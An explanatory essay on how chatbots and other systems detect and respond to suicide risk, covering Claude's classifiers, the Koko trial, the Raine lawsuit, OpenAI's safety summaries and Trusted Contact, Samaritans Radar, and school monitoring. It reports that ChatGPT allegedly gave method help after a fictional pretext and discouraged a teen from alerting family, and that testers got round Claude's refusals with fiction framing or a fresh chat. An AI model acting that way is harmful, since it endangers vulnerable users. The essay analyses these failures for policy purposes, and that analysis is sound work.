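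Claude handles a single alarming message almost perfectly and a long conversation much less reliably. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because in the 2026 tests one bad reply failed the whole conversation. But long conversations are also harder for the model. In another 2025 test, Anthropic had newer models continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm from the middle. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button, and older models had handled some of them badly. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of these conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

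The best argument for a separate classifier is that it didn't write Claude's earlier replies, so it has nothing to stay consistent with. Suppose that Claude's replies fail to offer help in 6% of the conversations that call for it, and that the classifier misses 30% of those conversations. If the two fail independently, a user gets no help in about 2% of cases. The true figure would be higher, since both can miss an indirect or coded message. Anthropic's scores measure Claude's replies, and neither its post nor its protocol gives the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, so nobody outside the company can calculate this rate with real numbers.

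The second detector could matter most in fiction. A Common Sense Media tester asked for a suicide note for a story, and Claude wrote a realistic one. The classifier looks for stories about suicide whether or not the writer is at risk, so it could put a helpline next to the note even when Claude has treated the request as fiction. It might help less with another weakness the testers found. After Claude refused to give information about harmful substances to a tester who seemed suicidal, the tester opened a new chat, asked again and got a detailed answer. With no sign of suicide in the new chat, a classifier that reads only the current conversation would have little to detect.

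Anthropic's own consumer app uses both the classifier and the system prompt that raised Fable 5.1 from 60% to 94%. Users of products that other companies build on Claude may have neither safeguard. Anthropic encourages these companies to add comparable protections but leaves the work to them.

### Do people use the helplines they see?

ChatGPT had already referred Rottenberg to 988, so it matters whether such referrals lead anyone to seek help. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested a way to make them work better in their 2019 paper, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*. Robert Morris co-founded Koko, which now supplies Claude's safety plan. At the time, Koko ran an app where people posted about their troubles and supported one another.

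The trial randomly assigned 39,450 people who joined Koko over six weeks in 2017 to one of two versions of the app. Classifiers checked every post for signs of a crisis, and when their confidence was below 95%, three human moderators decided, usually within two minutes. This process flagged 1,580 people, about 5% of those who posted. All of them saw a list of crisis services, and the control version showed nothing more. In the other version, people also rated how likely they were to use the services, and only 22% chose "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not using them and could tap one for a short answer. Among those who provided follow-up data, 53% just wanted to chat, 43% did not want anyone to call the police and 31% felt that their thoughts were too intense. Someone who tapped the reason about the police read that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1%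 of cases.

Several hours later, Koko asked whether they had tried any of the services. Of those who replied, 48.9% in the group with the extra step said yes, compared with 39.8% in the control group. But only 652 of the 1,580 replied. Counting everyone who didn't reply as not having sought help lowers the figures to 20.5% and 16.1%. The first pair of figures implies that the extra step led one more person to a crisis service for every 11 who were offered it, and the second pair implies one more for every 23.

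Because both groups saw the list, we cannot tell from the trial how many people would have sought help without one. Claude's banner most resembles the control version, in which somewhere between 16% and 40% of flagged people reported using a service. I would be surprised if the figure for Claude's users were as high as 40%.

Koko's users were mostly young and had come to the app for emotional support, while many people who see Claude's banner came to Claude for something else.

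The trial also suggests that false positives are hard to identify. Of the people Koko flagged, 281 said it had made a mistake and another 264 said they had been writing about someone else. Yet among those who answered the follow-up, 41% of the first group and 48% of the second reported using a crisis service, rates similar to everyone else's. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some had denied being in crisis for the same reasons that keep people from seeking help, such as fear of the police. Others may have been curious or looking for advice for a friend. Either way, an operator that counts every dismissed banner as an error will underestimate its classifier's accuracy.

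The extra step would be easy to add to a banner and needs no human reader or stored record. But Claude's replies can undermine it. In testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes endorsed users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services, even while directing them to human support.

Koko's users had accepted terms that allowed research on their posts, but nobody asked the people in crisis whether they wanted to be in this experiment. The researchers call it an open question how much such users should know. Motherboard later questioned Morris about a second randomized trial, which tested a brief intervention embedded in social media.

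### What state laws require

Two state laws now require some chatbots to show this kind of notice. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm. When a user expresses either, the operator must show a notice referring them to a crisis service such as 988. California's Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. Operators must also publish the protocol's details online and report on these referrals each year.

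Neither referral rule requires the operator to tell anyone except the user. It is less clear whether the rules cover Claude, because both laws concern chatbots that can sustain something like a personal relationship, and Anthropic presents Claude as an assistant. Anthropic's protocol does not mention either law, but it does what California's law requires and uses the statute's phrase "Evidence-based Methods" in a heading.

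More rules are likely. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year and records whether each one addresses detecting and responding to harm. California lets people sue over injuries that a violation causes. This gives operators a reason to set a low threshold for showing a banner, since a missed referral could bring a lawsuit and an unneeded banner almost certainly would not. Neither California's referral rule nor New York's limits how long an operator may keep the flags that trigger its notices.

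## Remembering risk across conversations: the Raine case and ChatGPT's safety summaries

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. Within months he was telling it about his anxiety and his wish to die. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations on his devices, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death. CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* describes their campaign for new protections. California's Adam's Law is named after Adam.

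A crisis banner responds to what someone has just written, but the danger to Raine built up over seven months and thousands of chats. His case raises the question of whether a chatbot should remember that someone was suicidal last week.

### What the software flagged, and what followed

The family's *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott et al., 2025) alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image Raine sent. By the complaint's count, the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. On his last night he uploaded a photograph that showed preparations for suicide, and the software gave it a self-harm score of 0%.

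The lawyers say OpenAI could have ended these conversations or sent them to human reviewers, but chose not to use either measure for suicide and self-harm. They say OpenAI never cut off any of the conversations, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

The passage that gives the scores doesn't explain how the lawyers obtained them. The family had Adam's chat history, and OpenAI lets outside developers use its moderation tool, so the lawyers may have run his messages through it after his death. If so, the scores show what OpenAI's software could have detected, which may differ from what the company had on file.

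The number of flags is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to the lawyers, by April Raine was writing to ChatGPT more than 300 times a day, or over 2,000 times a week. Twenty flags would be about 1% of those messages, and Verily's filter would wrongly flag about 20 of 2,000 harmless messages. The content of his messages was much stronger evidence than the count. The lawyers describe four suicide attempts within two weeks, and he told ChatGPT about all of them.

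On March 27, Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to leave it, and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". On that day at least, Raine wanted somebody to know, unlike Sophie Rottenberg, who had asked her chatbot for secrecy.

OpenAI denies that it is to blame. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and told the chatbot that people ignored his cries for help. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted his chats selectively, but does not address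 the flags.

Both sides could be right about the referrals. The lawyers themselves describe ChatGPT offering crisis resources and then answering his questions about methods. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told PolitiFact reporter Tuquero (2025) that naming a hotline while the conversation continues "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement". The dispute over what caused his death is much harder to settle, and a record of flags can't do it.

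If the allegations are accurate, software read a teenager's most private messages and correctly flagged 377 of them as dangerous, but the flags changed nothing. Raine lost privacy without gaining protection. A more sensitive classifier would not have helped him, because it would only have produced more flags that had no effect. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a later report of warnings that didn't reach anyone.

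### How safeguards weaken over time

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but might give an answer that breaks its own rules after many messages. OpenAI also said that its classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of content and failed to block what it should have. The company was adjusting its thresholds to fix this, which could help with the classifier's errors but not with replies that get worse as a conversation goes on.

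The lawyers point to test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scored 100% on single prompts asking for self-harm instructions but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. Harder questions in the second test may account for some of the gap, but Claude's scores fell similarly between single messages and whole conversations.

In a long conversation the model can still read an early warning, but in a new chat that warning is missing unless the software carries it over. ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default, had stored Raine's age and the fact that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline", the lawyers say. But they also allege that OpenAI instructed the model to "assume best intentions", so it treated each new request as innocent despite the evidence that had built up.

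On March 10, Raine told ChatGPT that he often fantasized about killing himself. Eleven days later he asked about a method. ChatGPT at first resisted and gave him crisis resources, but it answered after he said he was "building a character". A reminder of the earlier message would have given ChatGPT a good reason to doubt that explanation.

But remembering would not have been enough. In its last conversation with Raine, ChatGPT mentioned the date he had said he planned to die, and it still gave him technical help.

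### What a safety summary does

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about things a user said earlier that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For now they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI may extend the method to areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

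Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context to consider and how long to consider it. The company says it keeps the notes "only for a limited time" but doesn't say how many days. It also says the notes are not a general memory for personalizing replies.

Suppose a man writes on Monday, "I don't want to be alive after the 14th." On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks, "Can you write an ad to find my dog a new home? Someone has to take her by the 13th." On its own, the second message could come from someone moving abroad, and ChatGPT should simply write the ad. After Monday's message, it could mean he is putting his affairs in order.

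A safety summary might record that on Monday the user said he did not want to live past the 14th. With that note, ChatGPT could ask what is happening on the 14th and whether he is thinking of killing himself. It could still help with the ad, since finding the dog a home harms nobody and an abrupt refusal might end the conversation.

For this to work, some part of the system has to recognize that a request about a dog is relevant to suicide. OpenAI doesn't explain how the system decides this. If the software retrieves notes only when a new message already looks risky, it will miss the man with the dog. If it checks every new message against the notes, it will catch more such cases, but it will also monitor anyone with a note more closely than other users for as long as the note lasts.

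### How much the summaries help

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations it designed to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. It published the improvement in that rate but not the rate itself. Since no rate can exceed 100%, each improvement puts an upper limit on the earlier rate. The last column of this table gives that limit, assuming the improvements are relative.

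| Test | Reported gain in safe responses | Highest possible rate before the change |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% |

OpenAI's 50% gain in safe responses could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, which would leave one test conversation in ten without a safe response, or from 20% to 30%, which would leave seven in ten. If OpenAI meant percentage points instead, the earlier rate in long conversations about suicide and self-harm was at most 50%. Either way, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of those tests. The tests were deliberately hard, so its failure rate with real users at risk may be quite different.

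The 50% gain is weak evidence about stored notes, because it comes from single conversations, where ChatGPT can already read what the user wrote earlier. OpenAI trained it to make better use of that text, and an operator could do the same without keeping any record of who is suicidal. The 39% gain is relevant to the notes, but OpenAI doesn't separate their effect from that of the extra training that came with them.

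OpenAI also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that about two-thirds of the notes lost one point for a small error or, on a scale that starts at 1, that five in six were perfect and the sixth was entirely wrong, a difference that matters when a note is about suicide.

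In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without safety summaries. This is reassuring about the typical user, who presumably has no summary. OpenAI does not report how often its software writes a summary about someone who was never at risk, or how ChatGPT then treats that person.

### When the note is wrong

A false flag on one message may take a few seconds of the user's time with a banner, but a false note can affect every conversation until it expires. For example, a summary of the novelist's request for a scene in which Mara leaves her brother a goodbye note might read, "User asked for help writing a goodbye note to a brother." A grader checking facts might give this full marks because every word is accurate, but it leaves out that Mara is a character. When the novelist asks how to close a bank account the following week, the assistant might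 respond to the note by asking about suicide.

One such question does little harm. But if ChatGPT responds more cautiously whenever the novelist mentions death, medicine or money, it becomes less useful to them, even though they have done nothing unusual and have no way to find out why. The same could happen to someone who actually was suicidal on Monday but feels better by Thursday. The note was right when the software wrote it, but suicidal thoughts come and go, and an old note can make a chatbot treat a person as if they were still in crisis. A short expiry would limit both problems, though it would also miss some slow-building cases like Raine's.

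### Who can see the note, and who can demand it

A note that a named user wanted to die is effectively a health record, even if the law doesn't call it one. There could be many such notes. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If 0.15% of them still write about suicidal plans or intent in a given week, that is about 1.35 million people. OpenAI may write notes about only some of them, but it may also do so for people it has misread.

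Short summaries, like a classifier's labels, are much easier to search than transcripts, even if they add no new information to the chats OpenAI already stores.

Users can manage ChatGPT's ordinary memories in its settings or use a temporary chat, which creates no memories, though OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. When OpenAI announced safety summaries, it did not say whether users can see, correct or delete them, whether turning off memory stops them, or whether a summary outlasts the chat it came from. OpenAI has also announced a more private way of running safety checks for some business customers, but Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that it does not extend to consumer ChatGPT.

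Letting users see and correct their notes seems clearly right. The novelist could add that Mara is fictional, and the man with the dog could explain that he is emigrating. Whether to let users delete notes is a harder question, because someone who intends to die could erase the warning first. But that person could also switch to another chatbot, and OpenAI says Raine had obtained information about suicide from another AI platform. A note that users can't delete protects them only while they keep using the chatbot, and it gives them a reason to leave or to stop confiding in it.

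Stored conversations can also end up in court. In the Raine case, OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, and said in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. A court could probably also order the company to produce a safety summary, if one existed and was relevant. In a custody dispute, one line in a summary about a parent's suicidal thoughts could be more damaging than the full transcript, because it reads like a finding and leaves out the context.

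OpenAI doesn't define the "limited time" it keeps safety summaries, which matters a great deal because it can't hand over a note it has already deleted. Terms.Law, a legal information site, interprets OpenAI's privacy policy as promising deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for legal, security and abuse reasons. It is unclear whether that schedule covers safety summaries.

Records of risk can also be used against the company that keeps them. The Raines' lawyers cite the 377 flags as proof that OpenAI had detected the crisis. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that other families have brought similar claims and that a California court has joined many of the cases. An operator worried about such suits could respond more strongly to its flags, which might mean contacting relatives or the police on weak evidence. Or it could keep fewer records,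 which would protect users' privacy but leave a grieving family with less evidence.

Safety summaries come close to being a monitoring apparatus, because software reads identifiable conversations and OpenAI keeps a record of who may be at risk. If a summary only changes ChatGPT's reply, it doesn't act on people without their choice. But OpenAI has other systems that notify teenagers' parents, alert a friend whom an adult has named through Trusted Contact, or refer threats against others to the police. The company hasn't said whether those systems, or the staff who review threats, can use the summaries. It could resolve this by publishing a rule that the summaries may be used only to inform ChatGPT's replies.

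## Alerting a friend: Samaritans Radar and ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

A helpline banner or a more careful reply works only if the person in danger acts on it. A friend can check on them in person, so some operators have built software that alerts a friend. Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline, tried this in 2014 with Samaritans Radar, which scanned people's tweets without asking them. In 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which alerts one person the user has chosen.

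### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans launched Radar, a free app for Twitter users, on October 29, 2014. The app searched the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for keywords and phrases that suggested a person was struggling to cope. When it found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and asked whether they were worried. It did not notify the person who had written the tweet. Subscribers who answered yes went to a page of advice on offering support. Samaritans (2014) explained at the launch that the app gave people a second chance to see a worrying tweet they might have missed.

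Radar monitored everyone its subscribers followed, so a few sign-ups covered many people. According to *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), a petition by the technology writer Adrian Short, the app was already monitoring more than 900,000 accounts on its second day. Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014) gave figures for November 2 of 3,000 subscribers and a reported 1.64 million monitored accounts, nearly 550 per subscriber. Account owners could ask Samaritans to exclude them, but only if they had heard of Radar, and the charity then had to keep a list of everyone who had asked.

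Radar matched phrases, so a line from a sad song or a film could set it off. Digiday (2014), citing The Register, reported that only 4% of the flagged tweets had proved genuine, which means 24 false alerts for every true one. The figure comes from early press reports and is probably rough. Even at three times that rate, most alerts would have wrongly warned an acquaintance that a named person might be in trouble. False alerts could also cause subscribers to miss real ones, because someone who has opened 20 emails about song lyrics may not open the next.

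### Why people with mental illness objected

Samaritans told users that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". But usually only a few people read a public tweet, and many of them know the writer. Short's petition argued that Radar created new information, a judgment about the writer's state of mind, and sent it to people the writer might have no reason to trust. Anyone could follow a public account and subscribe, so a stalker or bully could get an email when their target was most vulnerable. One blogger, quoted in Responsible Data's *Reflection Stories 2, Communication*, called it "terrifying to think that anyone can monitor your tweets".

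People with mental illness also used Twitter to support one another, often using the phrases that Radar searched for. Many said they would censor themselves or leave. According to the petition, the app was also putting some people off phoning the Samaritans helpline.

Nobody counted how many people stopped posting, and angry posts in the first week of a controversy don't reliably predict what people do later. But the people who posted were reacting to a real detector, whereas the therapy clients who told researchers why they hid suicidal thoughts were describing human listeners. The angry posts make it more likely that some people would confide less in a chatbot that could alert others without their consent.

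Samaritans suspended Radar on November 7, nine days after the launch, and apologized a week later. It closed the app for good in March 2015 and says it deleted all the data.

### What the regulator decided

Samaritans argued that it was not processing personal data and was not the "data controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data and is legally responsible for it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, disagreed on both points in a December 2014 letter to the charity, which Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) prints in full. Radar stored account IDs, the flagged tweets and a count of flags for each person a subscriber followed. Some of the tweets probably revealed information about people's mental health, which the law protected more strictly.

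The ICO accepted that the tweets were public but said that Samaritans still had to use them fairly, in ways the writers could reasonably expect. Few people would expect a tweet to trigger an email from a suicide prevention charity, which carries far more weight than the tweet alone. The ICO also questioned whether a system with so many false alarms could be fair. It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the Data Protection Act. The blog's headline presents this as a definite failure to comply. The ICO imposed no penalty in the letter and noted that nobody had complained of actual harm in the few days the app was running.

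Radar scanned public posts rather than private conversations, but otherwise it was a monitoring apparatus. It analyzed what identifiable people wrote, kept a tally of who seemed at risk, and contacted others about them without their consent. Samaritans had spent a year on it and taken advice from academic linguists. However, most of the people who tested the app were connected to the project, and many wanted it to succeed. Testers who expected Radar to scan their own tweets during a bad time might have raised the objections before the launch.

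### How Trusted Contact works

On the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company said it was considering letting users opt in to having ChatGPT contact someone for them in severe cases. It began releasing the feature on May 7, 2026. The steps in this table come from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

| Step | What happens | Who learns what |
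|---|---|---|
| Nomination | An adult user names one other adult in the settings and gives an email address | OpenAI gets the contact's details |
| Acceptance | The contact has a week to accept, and the feature is off until they do | The contact learns that the user chose them |
| Detection | Software flags a conversation about suicide as a serious safety concern | Nobody yet |
| Warning | ChatGPT says it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first | The user learns of the flag |
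| Human review | A small trained team assesses the conversation, with the aim of finishing in under an hour | Reviewers see what the user wrote |
| Notice | If the reviewers are concerned, the contact gets a short message | The contact learns that suicide came up, but sees no transcript |

The warning to the user is the biggest improvement on Radar. OpenAI promises that, under this feature, reviewers will see a conversation only after ChatGPT has told the user that it may notify the contact. This gives the user a chance to call the friend before OpenAI contacts them.

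But people the software flags by mistake also see the warning. A novelist working on a suicide scene might read that ChatGPT may notify her sister, and a reviewer might then read her draft. The reviewer should stop the alert, but by then the mistake has done her more harm than an unneeded banner would. Someone in real danger might respond to the warning by closing the app or switching to another chatbot. OpenAI has not published figures on how people react to the warning, how many alerts it sends, or how many of those alerts are mistaken.

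Human review should prevent most of Radar's kind of error, but it's hard to do quickly for a service this large. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or nine million people, had a trusted contact. A filter as accurate as Verily's would flag about 100,000 of them a week, around 90,000 by mistake, and reviewers would receive some 600 conversations an hour. A small team could review each conversation within an hour only if the software used a much stricter threshold, which would miss more people at risk. Even an hour may be too long for somebody who has written, "It's tonight." OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service and that users should not rely on it alone.

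It is not entirely clear which conversations can lead to an alert. OpenAI's May announcement referred to self-harm, but its help pages now refer only to suicide. A user who cuts themselves with no wish to die might fit the first description but not the second.

### What the friend can do with a short message

In its sample notice, OpenAI tells the contact that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and that the system may have misread the conversation. The notice leaves out the transcript. This protects the user, who may have written about the contact, but it also keeps the contact from knowing whether the user plans to attempt suicide that night or has been thinking about death for weeks.

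OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to check in calmly, ask directly about suicide and call emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger. A friend who gets the notice at two in the morning and can't reach the user might reasonably call the police. The user, who had agreed to a friend's phone call, could then find an officer at the door, an outcome many people in Koko's trial feared. Agreeing on a plan in advance would make this less likely. OpenAI encourages users to talk to the contact before adding them and suggests wording such as "Checking in with a phone call would feel best for me." The two could also agree on whom to call if the user doesn't answer.

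### Does the software read everyone's conversations?

The user opts in to the alert but not to the scanning. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* says the company protects its services partly by "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated checks on users' prompts, uploaded files and ChatGPT's answers. Neither document limits this monitoring to people with a trusted contact.

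These documents describe monitoring in general, so they don't prove that the detector behind Trusted Contact runs on every account. But OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest that someone who seems suicidal set up the feature. That requires either the chatbot or a classifier to recognize suicidal thoughts in people who haven't enrolled.

Before the launch, Futurism asked what OpenAI would do when its software flagged someone who had not named a contact. In that case, Trusted Contact notifies nobody else. OpenAI also reviews conversations for other reasons, including threats of violence, which it may refer to the police, so an employee may still read the chats of someone who opts out of Trusted Contact. Opting out does stop OpenAI from using the feature to tell a friend, which is what Radar's critics feared most.

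### Few people may know the feature exists

In September 2026, an NPR reporter checked how ChatGPT tells people about Trusted Contact (NPR, *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). The reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never been told about it. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT then opened an account on her phone. The app welcomed her and asked her to choose a voice but did not mention the feature. When she asked about it by name, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after the reporter insisted that the feature belonged to ChatGPT.

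This was one new account, and the two women were speaking to ChatGPT in voice mode, where OpenAI says the feature is not yet available. That explains why ChatGPT might not offer the feature, but not why it denied that the feature existed. Someone who wanted to set up Trusted Contact could have given up at that point. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers, so nobody outside the company can tell whether thousands or millions of people have a contact.

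Holly Wilcox, the Johns Hopkins researcher, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. That seems right, and it would be easy to do. OpenAI could ask for an emergency contact during sign-up, as a doctor's office does, and let people skip the question. For now, OpenAI says ChatGPT may mention the feature when a user is already typing about suicide. The user would still have to find the setting, choose someone and wait up to a week for an answer, so the feature is unlikely to help that night.

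Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, tried the setup and found it simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Her nonprofit had held focus groups with people who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt, and the participants wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. They were already in peer support groups and knew that talking to others could help, so they are probably more willing than most people to name someone.

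Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Trusted Contact requires such a person to ask a friend to take on a responsibility, which they may feel they have no right to do. If the friend doesn't respond within a week, perhaps because the invitation went to spam, the user gets a message that seems to confirm the belief. Lockman doubts that a chatbot can replace a clinician who helps a patient work out whom to ask, but she still sees the feature as another chance for human support.

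Sophie Rottenberg, who wanted secrecy, might well have left the setting off. Raine was too young to use it, and OpenAI sends alerts about teenagers to their parents instead.

### Can a choice made when well bind someone in crisis?

The best argument for Trusted Contact is that people can foresee their own crises. A woman who knows she hides from everyone when she is suicidal may want her sister to find out anyway. If she says so in June, an alert in November follows her considered wishes, even if she would rather be left alone then.

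Psychiatry has a tool based on the same idea. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well writes down which treatments they want or refuse in a future crisis, and often names someone to decide for them. In a stronger version, called a self-binding directive or Ulysses contract, the person instructs clinicians to follow these wishes even if the person objects during the crisis. Gergel and colleagues surveyed 565 people with bipolar disorder in Britain and reported in The Lancet Psychiatry in 2021 that 82% supported self-binding directives.

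Trials of advance planning have had mixed results. Tinland and colleagues (2022) studied 394 people in France with serious mental illness who had been hospitalized involuntarily in the past year. They randomly assigned participants to usual care or to help writing an advance directive from peer workers, who had experienced mental illness themselves. Over the next year, 27% of those offered help had another involuntary admission, compared with 40% of the others. An earlier English trial by Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) tested joint crisis plans, which patients write with their clinical team, among 569 people with psychosis. It found almost no difference in involuntary admissions, with 18% among those offered a plan and 20% among the others.

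These trials measured hospital admissions among people with severe illness, not suicides or messages to friends. They also tested whether making a plan helps, not whether enforcing it over someone's objection does. They give some support to OpenAI's advice to talk to the contact first, but hardly any to making the choice irrevocable.

A third trial is more relevant to a feature that users set up themselves from a settings menu. Swanson and colleagues (2006) offered some patients in North Carolina a session with a trained helper to prepare a directive, and gave others only written information and referrals. In the first group, 61% completed a directive or named a decision-maker, compared with 3% in the second. OpenAI gives its users a help page, which is closer to what the second group received.

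Deciding when the earlier choice should prevail is also a problem. A doctor normally follows a directive only after judging that the patient can no longer make the decision. OpenAI's reviewers see only text, and a suicidal person can still be capable of deciding who should know. But a message to a sister intrudes much less than forced treatment, so it should need less justification.

### When the user changes their mind

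Suppose the woman who named her sister in June tells ChatGPT at 11 p.m. one night in November that she is going to kill herself. ChatGPT warns her that it may notify her sister. She opens the settings and removes her sister as her trusted contact.

OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* says users can remove a contact in a few taps and mentions no waiting period. It does not explain whether removal stops an alert that reviewers are already considering. If removal does stop it, the warning gives the woman up to an hour to cancel the help she had asked for. If it doesn't, OpenAI will contact her sister after she has withdrawn her consent. In either case, her sister gets a brief message saying she is no longer the contact. The message might prompt her sister to call, but her sister could just as easily assume the woman removed her after an argument or while tidying up her account.

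OpenAI could settle this by asking users in advance. When the woman named her sister, the app could have offered a second option, off by default, to send a pending alert even if she removed her sister during the review. Whiteside's focus group members might want that. Users who left it off could still cancel at any time. The option should cover only that night's alert, because she may have a good reason for removing her sister, such as her sister having told the whole family about the last alert.

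### When the contact is dangerous

Another user might have named her husband because he was standing beside her. Adding a contact takes a name, an email address and a ticked consent box, so he could even have added himself on her unlocked phone and then accepted the invitation. If he is abusive, the feature would alert him when she is at her weakest. He could use the alert to frighten her or to persuade relatives that she is unstable.

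OpenAI's limits partly help her. The contact must be a specific person who has accepted the role, so a stranger can't subscribe, as one could with Radar. Her husband doesn't receive her conversations, and the warning gives her a little time before he hears anything. But OpenAI tells him if she removes him, which could make him angry or suspicious. Each account can have only one contact, so she can't quietly add a friend as well.

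A rule that kept alerts going after removal would protect the woman with the sister but make things worse for the woman with the husband. This is a strong reason to leave it off by default and to ask the user about it separately, preferably some days after the contact has accepted. Letting users pause alerts without notifying the contact would also help, unless they had chosen to let a pending alert go out.

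The reviewers may be her best protection, because they see the conversation before any notice goes to her husband. OpenAI has not said whether reviewers check for signs that a user is afraid of the contact. If she has written that he hits her, they should not send him the notice.

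## Alerting parents: school monitoring software and California's Adam's Law

Trusted Contact alerts only someone the user has named. Teenagers usually have less say, because a school, a parent or a legislature decides who hears about a crisis. American schools were sending such alerts years before chatbot operators, so the schools' record is a useful guide to what these alerts lead to.

### How schools scan pupils' writing

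About 1,500 US school districts use Gaggle, which scans what students write in their school Google or Microsoft accounts, including essays, emails and chats. When the software finds possible signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, it saves a screenshot, and a Gaggle reviewer decides whether the matter is serious. The company emails the school about serious cases and phones about urgent ones. If nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

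GoGuardian's Beacon, a similar product, also covers searches and web pages on school devices. It sorts alerts by how serious they appear and sends them to staff chosen by the school.

Both products are monitoring apparatuses in the full sense. They can run at night and on weekends, and pupils have little real choice about being monitored because they need the account or the laptop for homework.

### What the alerts led to

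Ellen Barry described two cases involving school laptops in The New York Times in December 2024. In Neosho, Missouri, a 16-year-old used hers to tell a friend that she planned to overdose. Monitoring software alerted the school's head counselor, who contacted the police. By the time an officer woke her mother, the girl had already taken about 15 pills, and they rushed her to the hospital. In Connecticut, three officers came to a family's door around midnight to question a 17-year-old girl about a poem on her school laptop that she had written years earlier. Her mother called the visit one of the worst experiences of her daughter's life.

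The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. So about one alert in three was worth a look, which is much better than the 12% calculated earlier for Verily's filter among ordinary chatbot users. But Gaggle's reviewers had already discarded some false alarms. The Lawrence figures also cover violence and nudity, so the share of suicide alerts that were correct could be higher or lower.

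In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four school years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those examinations may have saved lives, but nobody has published how many of the students needed to be examined or how many confided in an adult at school again.

Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, looked for better evidence in 2023. School staff told them that alerts had identified at-risk pupils nobody had been worried about, but the researchers found no study that had properly tested whether the software prevents suicide. They also warned that many schools have too few counselors to respond to the alerts.

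The harm to privacy is better documented. In 2025, The Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring, and the district mistakenly sent them nearly 3,500 unredacted pupil documents. Anyone with the links could open the screenshots without a password. Pupils had written about depression, eating disorders and abuse, and at least six had potentially been outed to school officials by writing about their sexuality or gender.

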